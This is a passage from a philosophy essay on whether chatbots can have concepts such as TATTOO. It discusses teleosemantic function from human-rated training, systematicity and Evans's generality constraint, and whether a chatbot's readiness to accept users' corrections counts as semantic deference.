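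For the condition about selection, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on training with human ratings. People rank the model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, and engineers use the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which predicts how people would rank any answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Coelho Mollo and Millière still describe the language model's *proximate* function as predicting the next token. But they say it now also has the *ultimate* function of producing true statements, because the training rewards answers partly for matching the facts. If the model later states something false, it has failed at that function and so has misrepresented the world.

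They think that showing a network more of the world would not be a substitute. They imagine devices that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth, and a network that learns from these recordings to predict what comes next. The network would have far richer data than GPT-3, including the look of skin and the feel of an itch, as far as a recording could capture them. But it would still only be continuing a sequence, and nothing would yet make it right or wrong about what caused the recorded experiences. The thought experiment is a useful test of Butlin's contrast. If it is convincing, GPT-3's problem was its task, and adding pictures would not have solved it.

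Grindrod objects that it would be odd if post-training, a relatively marginal procedure that fits a model for specific tasks, gave the model's states their content. People became interested in whether language models mean anything because the models were so impressive, and the models owe their abilities mostly to learning to predict text. GPT-3 was already impressive before anyone trained it on ratings.

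The oddity is real, but it isn't clear that it counts against the argument. A process can give a system a new function even if it contributes little to the system's performance. Feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any animal to fly. The changes that made them useful in flight may have been slight, but flight is still one of the functions of a swallow's feathers. Similarly, a model may acquire a state that responds to descriptions of rashes while learning to predict text, and post-training may keep that state because it leads to accurate advice. In a summary of the paper for a philosophy blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that states survive further training because the information they carry helps the model to give true answers.

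A harder problem is that the ratings come from people, who can be wrong. If most raters believed that all tattoos fade within five years, the training would reward the model for agreeing with them. One could therefore say that the model's function is to produce answers that raters approve of, whether or not they are true. On Butlin's definition the makers' intention counts, and makers of a medical chatbot presumably intend its advice to be accurate, whatever mistakes their raters make. On an account that looks only at what the training selected, whether the model's function involves truth depends on how often the raters preferred an answer because it was true. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a function doesn't require reliability, since prey animals often "detect" predators that aren't there because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed predator. Some bad ratings therefore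 don't undermine their case, but it would fail for any subject on which raters were mostly guessing.

Training for medical accuracy is better in this respect. Suppose engineers scored a model's conclusions against diagnoses that doctors had later confirmed with a biopsy or a blood test. The actual condition of the skin would then help determine which of the model's states survived, and nobody's preference for a confident answer would affect the score. A text-only system is unlikely to get any closer than this to the frog that gets a fly. A general chatbot whose raters mostly judged tone and helpfulness is further away, so the case for saying that it represents skin is weaker.

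Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can give a model a new standard of success. In one experiment they cite, the prompt paired colour words with the numbers computers use to code colours, and GPT-3 then gave fairly good codes for colours not in the prompt. Whether a code is right depends on the colours. But the prompt didn't change the model's weights, so by Butlin's definition the colour task looks like an expedient function, unless the model's temporary state during the conversation counts as a modified artefact.

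Grindrod thinks that language models' words can be meaningful whether or not their internal states are. He draws on Millikan's theory of language, on which a word has a function because both speakers and hearers benefit from continuing to use it in a certain way. People go on saying "rash" because it gets hearers to think about rashes, which is useful to both. A new use of the word has this function if the function helps to explain why someone, or something, reproduced it. An ant that happened to trace the word in the sand would not meet this condition, but Grindrod argues that a language model does, because in learning where people use "rash" it becomes sensitive to what they use it for. This is a plausible account of words, but Butlin also needs the machine to have a concept that goes with the word. A machine without one could still produce a word that has its public function, but a user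 who corrected the machine would be correcting only its vocabulary.

Grindrod mentions that Butlin has since modified his position on language models, without saying how. By Butlin's original definitions, a model that engineers have trained to give accurate advice about patients belongs in the same category as the triage chatbot, even if it began as GPT-3. It is still uncertain how well its states match ours. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the possibility that training leads a model to track features of the world that don't match any human concept. For example, a state that is active for tattoos might really track marks that people tend to mention to doctors. They also ask which part of a modern system has the content, since a chatbot may consist of a model, a memory and a search tool working together. If the memory stores a patient's correction and the model produces the next reply, the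 concept TATTOO may belong to both together.

### Swelling on an ankle, swelling on an abdomen

Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system can have states with content without having a mind or understanding anything. In a comment on their summary, Wolfgang Stegemann objected that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes would make no difference, but they don't claim otherwise. Butlin also requires more than states with content. A frog may represent flies, but presumably it can't think that flies are scarcer than they were last year. Its representation works in one setting and drives one kind of response, whereas a concept can be used in many kinds of thought.

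In 1982, Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint, which says that a thinker who can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G must also be able to think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. For example, if a chatbot can represent that a patient's ankle is swollen and that her abdomen is tender, it satisfies the constraint only if it can also represent that her ankle is tender and that her abdomen is swollen.

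Elisabeth Camp distinguishes weaker and stronger ways of recombining concepts. On the weaker reading, the system need only be such that it would form a new combination if it received the right stimulus. An animal that can see that a fruit is green and that a bug is blue might think that the fruit is blue only when a blue fruit is in front of it, and might not be able to do anything useful with the thought. On the stronger reading, the system must be able to form new combinations more or less independently of what it is currently perceiving. A chatbot passes the weaker test if a patient writes "my stomach has swollen up" and it represents her abdomen as swollen. It comes closer to passing the stronger test if it considers that her abdomen might be swollen before she has mentioned it, and asks her.

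Butlin argues that chatbots could meet both standards and would do their job better if they did. A triage chatbot must recognize swelling wherever it occurs, whether in an ankle or a fast-growing lump on the abdomen, and apply what it knows about swelling in each case. It also has to form hypotheses. When a patient reports a rash, it may need to consider shingles, which she hasn't mentioned, and choose a question that would help rule it out. One way to do all this is to build representations from parts that keep the same content wherever they appear, as words do in sentences. Philosophers call a medium of this kind compositional. Compositionality is one possible explanation of systematicity, which concerns only what a system can represent.

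Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks would either fail to be systematic or succeed only by implementing the sort of symbol-processing machine they were supposed to replace. This didn't trouble Butlin, because a chatbot that implemented such a machine would still be systematic. But he was arguing about what future chatbots could do, and researchers have now tested real networks.

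The evidence that Millière and Buckner review in 2026 is mixed, and the results depend a good deal on what has to be recombined. In tests with artificial languages, standard networks of the type used for language models are almost perfect at putting familiar words into familiar structures. But they did very badly when Yao and Koller tested them in 2022 on producing structures that were not in their training data, such as longer chains of phrases like "the rash on the back of the knee". Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts later traced some of these failures to quirks in the format of the test answers, and removing those quirks improved performance significantly. Evans's constraint concerns the easier task, since getting from a swollen ankle to a swollen abdomen only requires putting a different word in the same place.

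A system must also keep track of which part goes with which. If a patient says that her ankle is swollen and her abdomen is red, a chatbot could have all the right concepts and still wrongly conclude that her abdomen is swollen and her ankle is red. Feng and Steinhardt found that, on specific tasks of this kind, language models keep a thing and its attribute together by marking both with a shared label in their internal activity. In a 2025 study, Y. Wu and colleagues trained a network to follow chains of assignments in simple computer programs, where one variable takes its value from another. The network first used shallow tricks that depended on the particular content, and later developed a general procedure that worked whatever the variables and values were. This is good evidence that a network can learn to recombine systematically, but weaker evidence about chatbots, because the network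 was trained on a formal task designed to require the skill.

Other results count against reliable recombination. Lake and Baroni showed in 2023 that a network trained on many small artificial languages could infer the rules of a new one about as accurately as people did, and that it made some of the same mistakes. Critics, including Woydt and colleagues in 2025, replied that it failed on trivial variations, such as instructions that called for more repetitions than its training examples had. A person who understands "jump twice" and "jump three times" can usually follow "jump nine times". The critics conclude that the network had learnt sophisticated pattern matching rather than the rules.

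Shea describes more precisely what may be different about people. Some transitions between thoughts are content-specific, because they work only in virtue of what the thoughts are about. A swollen calf after a long flight suggests a blood clot, and a system could learn that connection without being able to reason about swelling in any other way. Other transitions follow a procedure that is the same for any content. If a patient's swelling will go down only if she rests, and she isn't resting, then it won't go down. Human concepts seem to support both kinds of transition. A doctor can recognise a familiar pattern at a glance, and she can also combine the same concepts to reason about a case unlike any she has seen. If a chatbot had only content-specific connections, however many, it would combine ideas differently from her, and its good answers about familiar symptoms would hide the difference.

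The difference may not be so sharp. People are more likely to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, and Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models behave in much the same way. G. Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that models can form a general mechanism for solving syllogisms, but that stored knowledge about the world can override it when the two conflict. A medical chatbot with that weakness might reason correctly about an unusual combination of symptoms but still settle on a more familiar diagnosis. Doctors make this mistake too, and people don't conclude from it that they lack the concept of swelling.

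The stronger of Camp's readings is harder to test. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps may well mention shingles when the patient has only mentioned a rash. Although this looks like a hypothesis formed independently of the input, the word's appearance in the text is not enough. Millière and Buckner cite findings that the steps can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the final answer is right, and that models trained on nonsensical steps sometimes do better. The hypothesis has to influence the chatbot's next question, and to check this, one would have to change the hypothesis and see whether the question changes too.

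People would not satisfy Evans's constraint if it required that a thinker never fail to recombine her concepts. If it requires only a general ability that other factors can interfere with, present chatbots plausibly satisfy it for ordinary combinations of ideas like SWELLING and TATTOO. This is less plausible when the combination is long or strange, or when it conflicts with what appears most often in their training text.

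## What counts as deferring to other speakers

Even if a chatbot can think about marks on skin, something must make one of its concepts a concept of tattoos rather than of ink marks in general. Butlin thinks deference to human speakers can do this. He starts from a view he finds in the early work on social externalism. On this view, experts on a subject have detailed and accurate conceptions of it, which determine what their concepts refer to. Other people's concepts refer to the same things because those people are willing to accept correction from the experts.

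Butlin then gives a criterion for deference. The system must be disposed to change its use of a concept so as to keep in step with the experts. In particular, if it learns that experts do not take certain things to fall under the concept, it must be disposed to stop representing those things as falling under it. He adds that a system has this disposition if and only if it is also disposed to change its use of the corresponding word. In the case of "tattoo", the two sides are:

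disposed to stop representing pen marks as tattoos, on learning that experts don't count them
⇔ disposed to stop calling pen marks "tattoos", on learning the same thing

Deference to other speakers applies only to lexical concepts, which are concepts a thinker associates with a word. Someone may sort the creaks her stairs make at night in her own way, but if she has no public word for the different kinds, nobody's usage can show that she has sorted them wrongly.

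Butlin draws on Sanford Goldberg's *Experts, semantic and epistemic* (2009) for the non-expert's side of deference. A non-expert takes her concept to apply correctly to whatever the word applies to, without knowing what that is, and she intends or is disposed to use the concept accordingly. Suppose a woman hears that her new flat has a party wall and guesses that it is the one in the kitchen. If a surveyor told her that it wasn't, she would accept that she had been wrong. Goldberg's account adds to Butlin's criterion that she treats the surveyor's use of the phrase as the standard her own use failed to meet. Butlin's criterion mentions only the change in use, which a system might make without treating any use as correct.

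Butlin acknowledges the philosopher Mark Greenberg's 2014 complaint that nobody has properly specified what deference is or how it determines content. He replies that he needs to know only what a system must be like to count as deferring. That is fair, provided his criterion picks out the feature through which deference determines content in people.

Greenberg (2007), in *Incomplete Understanding, Deference, and the Content of Thought*, had already listed three possible accounts of deference. It might be no more than belonging to a community and not insisting on a deviant usage when the evidence is clear. It might be an intention to mean whatever the experts mean. Or it might be what Greenberg calls a revision tendency, where a speaker who notices that her use of a word diverges from other people's tends to bring it into line. Butlin's criterion is a revision tendency that covers the concept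 as well as the word. Greenberg thinks it would be a mistake to require anything stronger, because plenty of people talk about modems, baritone horns and surveyors with only a hazy idea of what these are, and do nothing more to match the experts' usage than accept an occasional correction. He also thinks it plausible that a speaker needs some minimal grasp of the word, such as its part of speech and roughly what kind of thing it refers to.

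### Before and after the correction

The criterion concerns a disposition, and a disposition can exist when nothing is triggering it, as a glass is fragile while it sits in the cupboard. If Butlin's chatbot was ready all along to accept correction about "tattoo", and this readiness gives it the concept TATTOO, then it had the concept before the user corrected it, just as Burge's patient had ARTHRITIS before his doctor spoke. Its first statement about the "tattoo" on the user's skin was a false statement about tattoos. The correction is good evidence that the chatbot already had the concept.

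One could hold instead that the correction itself supplies the concept. Until then the chatbot would have had only INK MARK, a concept that applies to ink on skin however it got there. Its first statement would have been true but badly worded, since there was an ink mark on the user's skin. This view has odd consequences. When the user replied that the mark wasn't a tattoo, she would not have been contradicting anything the chatbot had represented. And if the company ran a thousand copies of the chatbot at once, only the copy whose user had been drawing on herself would have TATTOO, although all the others would have responded to her in the same way.

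The correction also carries too little information, since it rules out pen marks but doesn't settle whether henna or grit under the skin counts. A chatbot that got its concept from corrections alone would now have INK MARK NOT MADE BY A PEN. The next correction would narrow that concept slightly, but the chatbot might never reach TATTOO. A standing readiness to be corrected avoids this problem because it covers corrections nobody has made yet.

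An exchange with a user can sometimes give a chatbot a concept it lacked, as may happen when a patient explains her family's private word for a rash that comes up after swimming. But Butlin's chatbot had already learnt the word "tattoo", so it could already be wrong about tattoos.

The advice the chatbot gives before the correction might show whether it was wrong about tattoos or just using the wrong word for a pen mark. Suppose it has picked up from medical texts that tattoos don't wash off and that removing one takes a laser. If it represents the pen mark as a tattoo, it may well warn the user that the mark is permanent. If it is only using the word loosely, it will suggest soap. After the correction, it will call the thing a pen mark and recommend soap in either case, so a researcher who looked only at the final reply would miss the difference.

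### Doctors, other speakers and the user

Butlin's criterion refers to experts, but in his example a patient corrects the chatbot. He suggests that a triage chatbot might itself be an expert on technical medical concepts, because its makers use a special process to keep its knowledge base up to date, and that it would defer to its users about other words. He presumably thinks that any competent speaker knows well enough what a tattoo is. But experts, the community of English speakers and the current user are three different authorities. We can't tell from the pen mark which of them the chatbot follows, because none of them would call it a tattoo. We could tell from other marks on the skin that the three would classify differently.

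| Mark | Doctors | Most English speakers | What one user might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design made with needle and ink | Tattoo | Tattoo | "My tattoo itches" |
| Drawing in marker pen | Not a tattoo | Not a tattoo | "That's not a tattoo" |
| Henna design | Not a tattoo, since the dye only stains the surface | Divided, as shops advertise "henna tattoos" | "My henna tattoo itches" |
| Cosmetic pigment in the eyebrows | Tattoo, since a needle puts pigment into the skin | Divided | "I haven't got any tattoos" |
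| Grit left under the skin by a fall | "Traumatic tattoo" | Not a tattoo | "I came off my bike" |

In the needle tattoo case, nobody has anything to correct. But if a standing disposition to defer is enough, the chatbot is still deferring, because it would have accepted a correction.

If a chatbot deferred to whoever was using it, it could not safely apply what it learned in one conversation to the next. For example, one patient might count her henna design as a tattoo, while the next patient doesn't count hers. If the reference of the chatbot's concept changed to suit each of them, "Tattoos fade within a month" would be true of some tattoos in the first conversation and of none in the second. A chatbot that deferred to the community would do better. It could keep one concept with a vague boundary, note that the first patient uses the word broadly, and ask what was in the dye, since some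 black henna contains a chemical that can cause a severe allergic reaction.

The user's own understanding of a concept may be incomplete. For example, a patient who has had pigment put into her eyebrows with a needle may sincerely deny that she has any tattoos. A chatbot that took her word for it would fail to ask about the needle, which is what matters if the skin is infected. In this case, the chatbot should defer to how doctors use the word "tattoo".

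But it should not always side with them. Knowing the most about skin doesn't make doctors the authority on the ordinary word "tattoo". Doctors also use the word for the marks left by gravel embedded in a cyclist's knee. If their usage settled what everyone means by "tattoo", anybody who thinks that people get tattoos on purpose would be mistaken, since cyclists don't mean to get gravel in their knees. It seems better to say that doctors have a second, technical sense of the word.

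Cappelen and Deutsch, in *Reference Without Deference*, raise a general version of this problem for the idea that experts determine meaning, asking what kind of expert could do so. A specialist in arthritis who speaks only Mandarin knows the disease as well as anyone, but it is hard to see how she could influence what an English word means. A linguist may know all about the word "arthritis" and nothing about joints. Even an English-speaking doctor, the obvious candidate, might be a world authority on the disease and still use the English word carelessly, perhaps because she always uses a Latin one. If we require the experts to be people who use the word correctly, we can't also say that their use determines what counts as correct.

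This seems to be a serious objection to Butlin's initial picture of experts. It weakens his overall argument less, because social externalism as he defines it requires only that the meanings of words help to determine the content of concepts. He can say that a word's meaning comes from the community's practice with it, and that doctors have as much influence over the meaning as this practice gives them, which is a good deal for "shingles" and not much for "tattoo". In *From Semantic Deference to Semantic Externalism to Metasemantic Disagreement*, De Brabanter and Leclercq (2013) likewise distinguish three kinds of semantic deference by whom or what the speaker relies on, and deference to an expert's definition is only one of them.

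A chatbot would then have to work out whom to follow about which word. A character in the dialogue *Disagreement and Deference* (2003) argues that critical exchange has to determine whom we defer to. People do this routinely. A patient may believe his doctor about his rash but argue with her about whether a tomato is a vegetable. Deferring well therefore requires some resistance to what others say, and it is doubtful whether a system with none counts as deferring.

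### Users who are mistaken, joking or talking about something else

Suppose a user has a tattoo that a friend made by hand with a needle and ink. She believes that only a machine can make a tattoo, so she tells the chatbot that hers isn't one, and the chatbot accepts this. On a strict reading, the chatbot hasn't met Butlin's condition, because the condition is about what a system does when it *learns* how experts use a word, and nobody can learn something false. But if a person believed the same user, we would say that they now had a false belief about tattoos, not that they don't defer.

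Whether a chatbot defers to the community or to its user shows in how it responds to later correction. If a user convinced someone that handmade tattoos are not tattoos, and a tattooist later explained that they are, a person who cared about the ordinary use of the word would change her mind back. A chatbot that did the same would have been deferring to the community all along, through a badly informed user. A chatbot that adopted whatever the latest speaker said, however badly informed, would be deferring to its users. It might have a concept, but one something like MARK THAT THIS USER CALLS A TATTOO, which it would be applying correctly when it agreed with the mistaken user.

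Cappelen and Deutsch give an argument that supports this suspicion of the individual user. Suppose Bob uses "dog" to mean *cat*, and Max wants his own word "dog" to mean whatever Bob means by it. When Max says "I own a dog", he still hasn't said that he owns a cat, even if Bob knows more about cats and dogs than Max does. They take this to show that deference isn't sufficient for sharing content. Their argument is strictly about what Max's words mean in English, and he might still be thinking about cats. But if a patient called her freckles "tattoos", a chatbot that went along with her would be learning something about her rather than what "tattoo" means.

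Jokes are another problem for a chatbot that defers to its users. Suppose a father writes that his three-year-old has given him a full sleeve of tattoos in green felt-tip. If the chatbot takes this as evidence that felt-tip drawings count as tattoos, it has failed to recognize that he is joking. Butlin treats working out what speakers mean in context as separate from having the right concepts. The two are harder to separate in a system that gets its concepts by deferring, because it can match its use of words to other people's only if it can usually tell their serious uses from jokes, slips and exaggerations. It doesn't have to do this perfectly, since small children take jokes literally and still learn the language.

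A user may also seem to be correcting the chatbot's use of a word when she is telling it a fact about her arm. Cappelen and Deutsch distinguish epistemic deference, which is roughly giving a lot of weight to what experts say about a subject, from semantic deference, which is wanting to refer to whatever the experts refer to with a word. Suppose the chatbot assumes that a mark on the user's arm was made with a needle, and she writes "It's not a tattoo, it's biro". The chatbot can accept this just because she knows her own arm, and it may already use "tattoo" exactly as she does. In Butlin's example, the chatbot apparently knows from the start that the mark was made with a marker pen, so the user can only be correcting how it uses the word. A test for semantic deference in a real chatbot would likewise need a correction that gives the chatbot no new information about the mark.

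### Whether readiness to change is enough

A spell-checker that accepts updates changes its behavior to match human usage. When the dictionary's editors admit a new spelling, the spell-checker stops underlining the word. It doesn't meet Butlin's criterion, though, because it never represented anything as a tattoo and so can't stop doing so. It also lacks the minimal grasp that Greenberg mentions, since a list of spellings doesn't indicate that tattoos are marks on skin.

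A harder case is a triage chatbot that changes its wording but not its reasoning. After the correction, it always writes "pen mark", but then asks whether the needle was sterile and how much laser removal would cost. It has changed its use of the word but still represents the mark as a tattoo, or at least still draws the conclusions that would follow if it were one. Engineers could produce this behaviour with a filter that swaps words in the finished reply. In such a case, one side of Butlin's equivalence holds and the other does not.

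Butlin could answer that the equivalence holds only for lexical concepts, and that a filter between a concept and a word breaks the association that makes the concept lexical. This answer is reasonable, but it means we can't infer the disposition for the concept from the disposition for the word without first knowing that the two are properly connected inside the chatbot. To know that, we need evidence about the chatbot's reasoning, which the change of word doesn't provide.

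Partial change is different from no change. Many people who know that a whale isn't a fish would hesitate if asked whether whales have gills, but it would be harsh to say that they had only changed their vocabulary. Similarly, if a chatbot dropped most of the conclusions that depended on the mark being a tattoo but still asked a stray question about needles, it would be natural to say that it had accepted the correction and failed to follow it through. A speaker can also innocently adopt a word without believing that it applies. A doctor talking to a child may go along with the child's word "tattoo" for a transfer from a packet of crisps without representing it as one.

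Greenberg raises a deeper problem about whether a revision tendency can give someone a concept. Suppose you can recognise jazz and I can't, but I defer to you about the word. On one common type of theory, having the concept JAZZ means having a mental state that reliably responds to jazz. My deference doesn't give me such a state. You may be out of the room when the music starts, decide not to correct me, or be too tired to hear it properly. You also can't correct me when I misclassify a record silently. At best my state will respond to your corrections, including the mistaken ones.

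A chatbot is in the same position. Its user never sees most of its intermediate steps and won't correct every mistake she does see. Between corrections, its TATTOO state will keep responding to pen marks. So if having TATTOO meant reliably picking out tattoos, the chatbot wouldn't acquire the concept just by being ready to accept correction.

Greenberg concludes that anyone who appeals to deference should treat it as an additional way of having a concept, alongside the expert's way. In *Troubles for Content II*, Greenberg (2014) then asks what the two ways have in common. If the expert has JAZZ because she responds to jazz, and the layperson has it because she defers, what makes both of these cases of having JAZZ? Greenberg compares the claim that whether a killing is a regicide depends on complicated social facts. The claim is true, but the dependence remains mysterious until someone adds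 that regicide is the killing of a king, and that complicated social facts make a person a king. An account of deference needs a similar explanation of what it is to have a concept.

Greenberg mentions one possible explanation in the 2007 paper, called the responsibility view. On this view, having a concept means being subject to the standard the concept sets, whether or not one is disposed to meet it. An expert and a layperson are both subject to the standard for calling something jazz, and the expert is just better at meeting it. This fits Goldberg's description of the non-expert, who takes the word's conditions of application as her standard without knowing what they are. The view also allows the chatbot to be wrong about pen marks for as long as nobody corrects it.

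Butlin doesn't say what could make a chatbot subject to a standard when a spell-checker merely gets updated, but his account of function suggests an answer. A triage chatbot that uses "tattoo" differently from its patients does its job badly. So the standard applies because of what the chatbot is for, and the disposition to accept correction helps the chatbot meet it more often. This explanation doesn't depend on the disposition alone, which is probably an advantage. It also helps to explain why the chatbot should resist the patient who denies that her eyebrows are tattooed, since going along with her would make its advice worse.

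### People who have concepts without deferring

People seem able to have a concept without deferring to anyone about it. Greenberg gives the example of someone who masters a difficult concept at school and gradually forgets part of it without noticing. She doesn't defer, because she doesn't think she needs to, but she may still have thoughts that involve the concept. He also mentions Newton, who reasoned successfully about limits in mathematics but had no expert to defer to, because nobody, himself included, could explain properly what a limit was. Cappelen and Deutsch add a rebel who refuses on principle to defer to experts, because he regards them as cogs in a machine of social repression. His use of "arthritis" still refers to arthritis. They also deny that Putnam and Burge ever relied on deference. They read Burge as simply stipulating that "arthritis" has another meaning in the other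 community he imagines, with everything else following from that.

Butlin can accept these cases, since he needs only the claim that deference is one way to acquire a concept. But the cases put some pressure on his claim that the chatbot would have TATTOO *in virtue of* its deference. If the rebel has ARTHRITIS because he is connected to other speakers who use the word, then perhaps a neighbour who defers has it for the same reason, and her deference plays no part. Cappelen and Deutsch think so. They emphasise causal connections among speakers, past and present, and doubt that anyone will find a set of behavioural dispositions that is necessary or sufficient for sharing reference.

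If they are right, a chatbot might share our concepts more easily than Butlin supposed, because stubbornness would not disqualify it. But Butlin would lose his explanation, since the tattoo case would show only that the chatbot is polite about its mistakes. We would instead have to ask whether it belongs to the web of speakers at all. The rebel may not be a good guide here, since he learnt to talk among people who corrected him many times before he had any views about repression. A chatbot that had never adjusted its words to anyone's would be much harder to count as one of the speakers.

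### Training on human text

Training adjusts a language model's use of words to fit human usage on an enormous scale before anyone talks to it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, suggest that language models could in principle share the content of human concepts through deference, and they say that this adjustment is enough to count as appropriate deference. They cite Butlin for this, but he denied that GPT-3 had such concepts, so their suggestion extends his view and would need further argument, such as an appeal to post-training.

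Training does look a good deal like a revision tendency. The training algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that the human writer actually used. The usual measure of the mismatch is

loss = −log P(the token the writer used)

Training revises a model when its predictions diverge from human usage. If the writer put "doodle" where the model gave a very high probability to "tattoo", the loss is large, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make "doodle" more likely in such a context.

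It is less clear that the model itself does the revising. When a tuner tightens a piano string to match a tuning fork, the piano doesn't defer to the fork. Similarly, the training algorithm adjusts the model from outside, and the weights normally stay fixed once training ends. A finished model might use "tattoo" exactly as we do but have no tendency to change its use if ours changed. The comparison with a piano isn't entirely fair, because children don't control the processes by which they learn to talk either. But a child who has learnt a word can go on to accept corrections about it. Butlin's criterion requires this readiness to accept correction, and having been adjusted to match other speakers doesn't guarantee it.

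Training also has no built-in preference for knowledgeable speakers. The loss is computed the same way for a dermatologist's sentence and a confused teenager's. A capable model may well learn that the two write differently, and predict "traumatic tattoo" in a case report and "henna tattoo" in a holiday diary. This sensitivity to usage is impressive, but a good mimic can have it without taking either speaker as the standard for her own use of the word.

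Training may still produce deference, even if it isn't itself deference. Human text is full of people correcting one another and accepting corrections, and post-training can reward a model for accepting a user's point. The trained model may then be disposed to change how it uses "tattoo" when someone corrects it in conversation. It can do this without any change to its weights, because the correction becomes part of the text it uses to produce its next reply. Unless the system has some kind of memory, the change disappears when the conversation ends, but that doesn't show that the model lacked the disposition. A woman with severe amnesia might accept a correction in the morning, forget it by the evening and accept it again the next day, and she would be deferring each time.

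Millière and Buckner themselves warn against making it too easy to belong to a linguistic community. They point out that Putnam required speakers to have certain intentions about what their words refer to, and they would like to see sustained experiments on whether language models can interact deferentially with people. Those experiments would have to study how a trained model responds to correction, since it is already clear that the model learnt from human text.

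### Users who learn their words from chatbots

Users may also defer to chatbots, as when a patient who isn't sure whether the mark on her knee is a tattoo asks one and takes its answer as final. In *Technohybridism*, Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) collect evidence that text from language models is entering human language. They cite an estimate that people used such models on at least 13.5 per cent of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and a preprint reporting that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech since ChatGPT came out. They point out that these findings concern who produces the words and not yet what the words mean. But they add that if meaning depends on a community's practices, a technology that takes part in those practices can alter meaning.

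There is no circle if people and chatbots defer to each other about different words. A patient might defer to the chatbot about "shingles" while the chatbot defers to the patient about "tattoo". That is Putnam's division of linguistic labour with a new kind of labourer. The trouble starts when each party defers to the other about the same word. Let *U* be the set of marks that a user calls tattoos, and *C* the set that the chatbot calls tattoos. If each is disposed only to match the other, they will settle down as soon as

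*U* = *C*

but any set of marks whatever would satisfy this. They could agree that henna counts or that it doesn't, or that freckles do, and nothing in their arrangement would make one agreement better than another. Mutual deference can keep a meaning in place once there is one, but it can't choose it.

Long chains of deference are a problem among humans too. Woodfield (2000) observes that a modest expert may defer to a greater one, and asks whether this could go on for ever. He criticises two theories on which it could not. Perhaps, then, a word doesn't need a final authority who defers to nobody, but it does seem to need something besides deference. "Tattoo" has studios, needles, minimum-age laws, and many tattooed people who never relied on a chatbot for the word. A word for a mood or a personality type, which people mostly learn and use in conversation, has less to keep its meaning stable,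 so users and chatbots that defer to one another could shift it more easily.

A shift of that kind need not be a mistake. If chatbots kept calling henna designs tattoos, and English speakers gradually all came to do the same, then "tattoo" would apply to henna and the chatbots would be using it correctly. They would still have been wrong before the community changed. Liapis and Panagopoulos insist that a pattern in machine output has no authority of its own and can become a norm only through what people and institutions do with it. On that view, the human community still sets the standard for the chatbot's concept, even when the chatbot has helped change how the community uses the word. But agreement between the two becomes weaker evidence that the chatbot is deferring, because a user who says that henna is a tattoo may have got the idea from the chatbot.

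## Whether deference needs an intention

Butlin's criterion for deference requires only that a system be ready to change how it uses a word and the concept that goes with it. Saul Kripke asked for more in *Naming and Necessity* (1980). In his example, parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it passes from speaker to speaker until it reaches a man who has heard of Richard Feynman but couldn't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, another famous physicist. The man can still refer to Feynman, because his use of the name belongs to a chain that leads back to Feynman. But Kripke adds that a person who learns a name must intend at that point to use it with the same reference as the speaker he heard it from. If Kripke hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit his pet aardvark, he doesn't meet this condition, and his "Napoleon" doesn't refer to the emperor.

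A deferential intention is an intention to use a word with the meaning other people give it. If deference requires one, that is a problem for Butlin's view that chatbots can acquire human concepts by deferring to their users. A chatbot might stop calling a pen mark a tattoo whenever a user objects and still intend nothing by its words. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, reports a broad consensus that language models have no mental states in the sense that we do, and intentions are mental states.

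Most of the work on this question since Butlin's paper asks whether a model's words refer, so that "tattoo" in a chatbot's reply stands for tattoos. Butlin makes a different claim, that the chatbot has the concept TATTOO. The word "dog" on a garden gate refers to dogs, but the gate has no concept of a dog. So an argument that a chatbot's words refer wouldn't establish that it has the concept. An argument that its words mean nothing would count against Butlin's claim, though, because he thinks the chatbot acquires the concept through the word.

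### Luke, the ants and Peano

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the best-known argument that a model's words can refer. In their example, some ants at a picnic happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because Gödel proved this. So Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano.

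Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. He has just met the name, in a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. His only substantive belief about Peano is false, though it would be true of Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that reference depends on a word's natural history, not on knowing about a thing or having dealt with it. By natural history they mean the causal and historical links between a community's use of the word and what the word refers to.

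A language model trained on the same article might produce the same sentence. A sceptic will raise the grounding problem, since the model received only strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people wrote those strings to refer to Peano, and that the model needn't know this any more than Luke does. In their view, reference depends on whether the model belongs to our speech community in the right way. They don't claim to settle that, but they think a model that converses in ordinary ways looks more like Luke than like the ants.

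The paper's final example is Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and responds to his brainwaves, and he gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would say that he had joined our speech community and could refer to Peano. The example is convincing evidence that isolation needn't prevent reference. But Izzy has a human brain and evidently wants to get out, so the example doesn't show whether a word's history would be enough for a system to refer if it wanted and intended nothing.

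Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick intention, to refer to whatever fits one's beliefs, from a thin one, to refer to whatever the word's history in the community determines. The thick intention can't be what matters, since it would make Luke refer to Gödel. The thin one might be necessary, but it can't involve explicit thoughts about reference or speech communities, because small children use names successfully without such thoughts. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a language model could have such an intention. One might hold, for example, that intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own. They warn only against setting a higher standard for models than for children.

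Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, extract a principle from this argument that they call weak deference. It holds that a use of an expression has its conventional meaning if the user acquired the expression by interacting with a community that has a history of using it with that meaning. This condition is too weak. In Kripke's example, a man acquires the name "Napoleon" from a community that uses it for the emperor, then gives the name to his aardvark. The principle implies that he still refers to the emperor when he calls the aardvark by its name. Acquiring a word from people is therefore different from adopting their use of it, and anyone who argues that chatbots acquire concepts by deference has to explain the difference without assuming that chatbots have intentions.

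### Training in place of an intention

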